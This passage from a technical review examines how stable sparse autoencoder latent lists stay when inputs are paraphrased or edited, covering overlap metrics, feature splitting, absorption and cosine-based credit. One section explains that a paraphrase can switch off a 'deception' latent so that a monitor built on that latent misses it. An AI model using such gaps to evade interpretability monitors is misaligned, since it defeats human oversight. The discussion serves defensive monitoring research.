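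The method did not help on Gemma 2 9B, where sensitivity went from 0.647 to 0.639, a difference within the noise. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's less crowded cutoff, where only 18.6% of inputs had a gap under 0.01. Their third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, makes me doubt that explanation. It had the most crowded cutoff, at 74.4%, but its rare latents already had a sensitivity of 0.929, and the method raised this only to 0.946. A gap of 0.01 may be tiny on one model's scale of scores and substantial on another's, so these percentages are a poor basis for comparing models.

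### Thickness, an earlier version of the same idea

Researchers had already linked the stability of top-k saliency lists to the gaps between scores. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, defined a "ranking thickness" for pairs of input features, such as two pixels. For an input on which feature i is more important than feature j, they measured the fraction of the straight line from that input to a slightly changed one on which i stays ahead. The pair's thickness is the average of this fraction over many changed inputs, and a value of 1 means that the order never flips.

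That fraction is hard to optimize, so they replaced it with the average gap in importance along the line. For changes of size up to ε, they give the lower limit

thickness ≥ h − (ε/2) × ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where h is the gap on the original input and Hᵢ describes how fast feature i's importance changes with the input. A pair is safe if its gap is large or if the two importances change together. A latent's margin corresponds only to h, so thickness also includes the other half of the problem, the movement of the scores.

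Chen and colleagues cover a whole top-k list by averaging over all pairs of one feature inside the list and one outside it. This average can be large even when one pair is vulnerable. For the eight latents at k = 4, the average gap is 4.1, although D and E are only 0.1 apart. A later version, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), compares only pairs of features on either side of the kth place, because features far down the ranking rarely get near the top.

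On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, thickness tracked the number of steps an attacker needed to flip the first pair much better than the model's curvature did. Chen and colleagues also trained networks to have larger gaps and less curvature, which raised the top-50 overlap after an attack from 45.5% to 71.6% on a dataset of brain networks. The effect of each term depended on the data. On bank-marketing records, larger gaps alone raised the top-8 overlap from 83% to 100%, but adding the curvature term lowered it to 80%. On CIFAR-10 images, larger gaps alone had almost no effect, while the two terms together raised the top-50 overlap from 66.5% to 75.0%.

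Larger gaps helped some classifiers but hurt Huang and colleagues' autoencoders, probably because a classifier's gradients can change considerably while it still predicts the right labels. An autoencoder uses its scores to rebuild the activation vector, so forcing them apart directly damages the reconstruction.

### Splitting a score into near-threshold and other losses

A stability score could report how many losses were narrow crossings. For each lost latent, a researcher would record the margin before and after the edit. If both lie within some distance t of zero, the loss is a near-threshold one. When k equals the number of latents active before the edit,

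1 − overlap = (near-threshold losses + other losses) / k

In the running example, D's margin goes from 0.1 to −0.3. If an edit silences A instead, A's margin goes from 7.0 to −2.0. Top-k overlap is 0.75 in both cases, but with t = 0.5 only D's loss counts as near-threshold. This classification depends on t, so the researcher should choose t beforehand, for example as the amount that active latents' scores typically move when only the punctuation changes.

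No published study appears to have split an overlap score like this. The JumpReLU counts come closest, but they group latents only by their initial activation. A latent that began just above its threshold and fell far below it because the paraphrase dropped a concept would look like a narrow crossing. Huang and colleagues' drop rates for TopK also combine latents that are outranked by others with those whose scores fall to zero or below.

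Bolik and colleagues sort lost latents by their encoder scores on the new input. They call a latent "not emitted" if its encoder direction is roughly at right angles to the new activation vector, and "suppressed" if its score is clearly negative. For JumpReLU autoencoders, they judge "clearly" relative to the learned threshold. This classification could be combined with the starting margins, since both need only the encoder scores on the two inputs.

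The same scores would allow a tolerant version of top-k overlap that counts a latent as kept if it ends up just below the cutoff. Kamath and colleagues used a similar rule for images, counting a pixel as kept if it had moved only slightly. Latents have no positions, so the tolerance would apply to their scores instead. Unrelated inputs would also score higher under this rule, particularly with a large active budget. In Huang and colleagues' autoencoders with a budget of 128, a tolerance of 0.1 would add roughly ten latents per text.

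## Does a low score mean that the explanation has changed?

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation has changed. Top-k overlap compares the index numbers of latents, and two latents with different numbers can stand for nearly the same concept. If an edit replaces one latent for percent signs with another latent for percent signs, the overlap falls as much as if a latent for dogs had replaced it. Someone reading the two lists would see no difference in the first case, but a program that monitors only the original latent would fail to detect the percent sign in either case. Whether the explanation has changed therefore depends partly on what it is used for.

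### How one concept ends up in several latents

The simplest cause of a low score is feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, which splits into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", so capitalizing a word could swap one for the other.

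Absorption is harder to spot. A general latent seems to track a concept but doesn't activate on some examples of it, because a more specific latent represents the general concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts, one of which occurred only together with another. In training, the general latent stopped activating whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both concepts. The autoencoder can then reconstruct these inputs just as well with one active latent instead of two, so training for sparsity favors this arrangement.

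"A is for Absorption" describes a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that identifies words starting with S fairly well but does not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Zeroing that latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the latent that points in the "starts with S" direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" latent also carried the information that the word starts with S. Changing "small" to "short" in the input could therefore switch off the "starts with S" latent even though both words start with S.

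Large autoencoders can also merge concepts into a single latent. In an illustration by Leask and colleagues, a small autoencoder has three latents for colors and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each colored shape. Changing a red square to a blue square replaces one of the two active latents in the small autoencoder, so the overlap is 0.5. In the larger one, it replaces the only active latent, so the overlap is 0.

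Near-duplicates within a single autoencoder may be uncommon. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyzed public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and found few latents with a neighbor whose decoder direction was extremely similar. Some of the autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but those still in use were atypical. Near-duplicates were more common in an image model. They may also be more common among the latents likely to appear in a top-k list. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found more redundancy among the latents that supply the largest share of the activation.

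### Giving credit for similar replacements

Researchers who select genes from medical datasets have the same problem. Genes involved in one biological process often rise and fall together, so a method may pick one gene from the first dataset and its near-twin from the second. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, argue that this should count as stable, because the method has chosen the same information both times. For two sets with k₁ and k₂ features, their score is

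(shared + adjustment − expected) / (√(k₁k₂) − expected)

The adjustment gives credit for features that are similar but not shared. "Expected" is the average value of shared plus adjustment across random sets of the same sizes. This average depends on which features resemble each other, so it is estimated by drawing random sets 10,000 times.

They tried four adjustments, all of which ignore similarities below a threshold of 0.9:

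- **Matching** pairs each unshared feature with at most one similar feature from the other set, and makes as many pairs as possible.
- **Greedy matching** pairs the most similar features first.
- **Counting** finds how many unshared features in each set have a similar partner among the unshared features of the other, and takes the smaller number.
- **Averaging** works like counting but adds up average similarities, so a partner at 0.9 earns 0.9 instead of 1.

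The four methods gave almost the same results on every pair of subsets of seven artificial features and on four real datasets. Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend the counting method because it is the fastest.

For latents, a natural measure of similarity is the cosine between decoder directions, because a latent's decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. Pair each latent that left the list with at most one that entered, choosing the pairs so that their cosines add up to as much as possible. Then

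credited overlap = (shared latents + sum of the pairs' cosines) / k

In the running example, A, B and C stay and E replaces D. If the decoder directions of D and E have a cosine of 0.9, the credited overlap is 3.9/4 = 0.975, compared with a plain overlap of 0.75. This is the averaging score without its correction for chance. The result depends on how the rule treats moderate cosines:

| Cosine between D and E | Plain overlap | Credit equal to the cosine | The same, only from 0.7 up | Full credit from 0.7 up |
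|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A threshold keeps many small, meaningless cosines from adding up, but no single value suits every autoencoder. Leask and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B to decide whether a larger autoencoder's latent duplicated one in a smaller autoencoder. They based these values on whether adding the latent improved or worsened the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction.

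One-to-one pairing seems the better choice for latents. Suppose that P, Q and R leave the list and X, Y and Z enter. P and Q both resemble X, and R resembles both Y and Z. Counting every latent that has a match gives three replacements, although only two pairs can be formed without using a latent twice. Speed matters less than in gene selection because a list of 32 latents is short.

Credit also raises the score of unrelated inputs, as neighborhood tolerance does for saliency maps, so the baseline needs the same credit.

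### What the credited score hides

Suppose k is 10. If an edit replaces all ten latents with near-duplicates at a cosine of 0.9, the credited overlap is 0.9. If it keeps nine and replaces the tenth with an unrelated latent at a cosine of 0, the credited overlap is also 0.9. The plain overlap is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so reporting it alongside the credited overlap distinguishes the two. Neither score would change if a replacement were only a tenth as active as the latent it replaced.

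The credited score handles merged concepts well. If the directions for red, blue and square are at right angles to each other and equally long, the latents for "red square" and "blue square" have a cosine of 0.5, so the large autoencoder's credited overlap is 0.5, the same as the small one's.

Comparing latents in pairs by their cosine fails under absorption, because it ignores how strongly each latent activates. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, too low for any sensible threshold. The general latent's cosine is about five times as large, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so both add about the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's activation vector.

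The remedy is to compare the lost latents with the new ones as sets, by multiplying each latent's activation by its decoder direction and adding up the results within each set. If the two sums are close, the new latents together make about the same contribution to the reconstruction as the lost ones did, even if no single pair matches. A researcher interested in one concept can compare the sums along that concept's direction only.

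Retraining experiments give some evidence that a set of latents can be more stable than its members. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They called a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other runs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Individual unstable latents almost never reappeared in other runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run. Some agreement between runs is unsurprising, because the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole activation space.

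The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-word prediction than removing stable latents, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed to allow for how rarely they activate. Gerasimov and colleagues did not edit any inputs, though, and a latent that fails to reappear in another autoencoder may still be stable when the input is paraphrased.

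### Does a high cosine mean the same concept?

In theory, a low score does not have to mean that the explanation has changed. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never activate on the same input. They also prove that two latents can have decoder directions at right angles but always activate together in fixed proportion. Both can happen even when the autoencoders reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

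They also consider whether two latents have the same effect on the model's output. If the output responds linearly to the activation vector, then

similarity of effect = co-activation × cosine between the output changes

where co-activation is 1 for latents that always activate in proportion and 0 for latents that never activate together. This makes the combined measure unsuitable for judging a swap. A latent that activates only on the original wording and a near-duplicate that activates only on the paraphrase have a co-activation of 0, so their similarity of effect is also 0, even if they push the output in the same direction. The second factor alone is more useful here. It can also differ from the decoder cosine, because later layers can turn directions at right angles into the same output change.

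In practice, latents with a high decoder cosine often activate similarly. Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 autoencoders of different sizes and found that, above a cosine of 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly latents activated. Two latents with a cosine of 0.99 activated strongly on the same inputs and raised the probability of similar words. The relationship may be weaker within one autoencoder, because training for sparsity discourages redundant latents from activating on the same input.

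The written labels of latents give a more direct view of meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* matches latents between two training runs and prints their automatically written labels side by side. In shortened form:

| Cosine | Label in the first run | Label in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Short country names in Supreme Court citations | Characters inside longer words, often not English |
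| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal text | Punctuation or short words between clauses |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations | Punctuation marks |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers | Percent signs after numbers |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" |

The labels agree at 0.75 and above and differ below that, but the researchers' choice of examples exaggerates the contrast. They picked pairs in which both labels described their latents well for scores above 0.7, and pairs in which the first label was good and the second poor for scores below it.

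A high cosine similarity between decoder directions can also come from poor training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder with too many or too few active latents mixes related concepts into each latent, which makes their decoder directions more alike. In its tests on artificial data, the average similarity between directions was lowest when the number of active latents was right. Credited overlap could therefore make a badly trained autoencoder look more stable.

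*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched latents from different training runs have the same effect on an image model's output, and compares the results with predictions based on cosine similarity. Across two halves of the images, a "layer rule" repeated fewer incorrect predictions than the cosine rule did. This is some reason to measure the effect itself rather than infer it from cosine similarity.

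### When the particular latent matters

Some uses of an autoencoder depend on one particular latent. For example, an auditor might raise an alarm whenever a latent for deception activates. If a paraphrase switches that latent off and a near-duplicate takes its place, the alarm won't go off, even though the credited overlap can be 0.975. Interventions can also fail, because switching off one latent does not remove a concept that another latent now represents. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption may make latents inherently unreliable as classifiers, particularly for behaviors such as bias and deception.

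Tracking a group of latents instead of one helps with splitting. A classifier that used both the lowercase and the capital "L" latents recognized words starting with L clearly better than one that used a single latent. Absorption is harder to fix this way because the absorbing latents are often tied to single words, so the group would need a latent for each word. On average, no autoencoder's first-letter latents did as well as a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

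Such a monitor should count only the same latent as a match. But the auditor needs to know how often that latent still activates when the text is paraphrased, so the right score is the per-latent sensitivity that Huang and colleagues measure, not strict overlap.

The same problem arises when a person reads the list. The autoencoder with the "short" latent averages about 59 active latents per token. If an edit removed only that latent from a list of 59, the overlap would be 58/59, or 0.98. Yet zeroing it affected the model's first-letter answer far more than zeroing any other latent. Giving credit for similar replacement latents can only raise the score further. In Li's patching test on verb agreement, by contrast, a large turnover of latents explained little of the change in output.

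Weighting latents by activation does not fully solve this either. Zhang and Wang found that an autoencoder's ten most frequently active latents account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. These latents are likely to remain on the list after most edits, so they raise the shared activation mass even when the rest of the list changes.

### Do changes in the list follow human judgment?

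Bolik and colleagues made the broadest attempt to compare sets of latents with human concepts. They tested language models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. They first checked that overlap between sets of active latents is meaningful. Among 30,000 text snippets, those that shared many latents formed recognizable groups, such as reports from political conferences.

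Their first main experiment used human typicality ratings from 1970s psychology studies. They grouped the rated words by the Jaccard similarity of their active sets and compared the groups with the human categories, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. One autoencoder for the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 0.42 at its best layer, compared with 0.47 for the model's own activation vectors. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.30 against 0.43, but one autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B scored slightly higher than the activation vectors, at 0.47 against 0.44.

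Neither method reproduced the human typicality ratings. For most categories, the rank correlation with the human order was close to zero. It was also close to zero for similarities between the model's own activation vectors, so the autoencoder is very unlikely to have caused the mismatch.

The second experiment, the yellow shovel test, added adjectives to 200 nouns, mostly for color, size and condition. In deeper layers, a single adjective typically removed about half of a noun's original latents, and adding four more raised the loss by only about 20 percentage points. When the researchers compared each phrase with the one before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

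That pattern suggests that some latents switch off because the first adjective changes the noun's grammatical setting and moves it later in the sentence, since some latents respond to position. Inserting a word that doesn't change the meaning would show how many latents switch off for these reasons. The experiment didn't include this control, and it didn't measure how many of a noun's latents switch off when a different noun replaces it.

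Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's activation vector to test how much of the loss could be due to interference. In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with positive coefficients removed about as many latents as real adjectives did. But the mixtures removed latents mainly in early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives removed more in later layers.

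The researchers conclude that the changes in the active set do not match human judgments of conceptual change. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because people rated only typicality and were not asked to judge the adjective edits. The researchers assume that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel. This assumption is safe for color but less safe for condition, since people might well consider a broken shovel less of a shovel. The experiment does show that active sets do not grow by simple addition, which matters to anyone who reads them as lists of properties.

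### Comparing the labels

A more direct test would compare the written labels of the lost latents with those of their replacements. No published study appears to have done this for edits to an input. The closest is by Bolik and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini write a label for each of up to 100 lost latents per layer, then predict from the label which new texts would activate the latent. The labels of lost latents did slightly worse on average than those of latents that stayed active, but the difference was mostly within the spread of the scores. These scores measure how well each label fits its own latent, not whether a replacement means the same thing.

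Such a study would have to separate changes in meaning from changes in wording, because a language model may describe the same latent differently each time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labeling procedure account for most of the variation in label scores. Labeling some unchanged latents twice would give a baseline for how much descriptions of the same latent differ. People could then read the two lists of labels, without knowing which text each came from, and judge whether the lists describe the same content.
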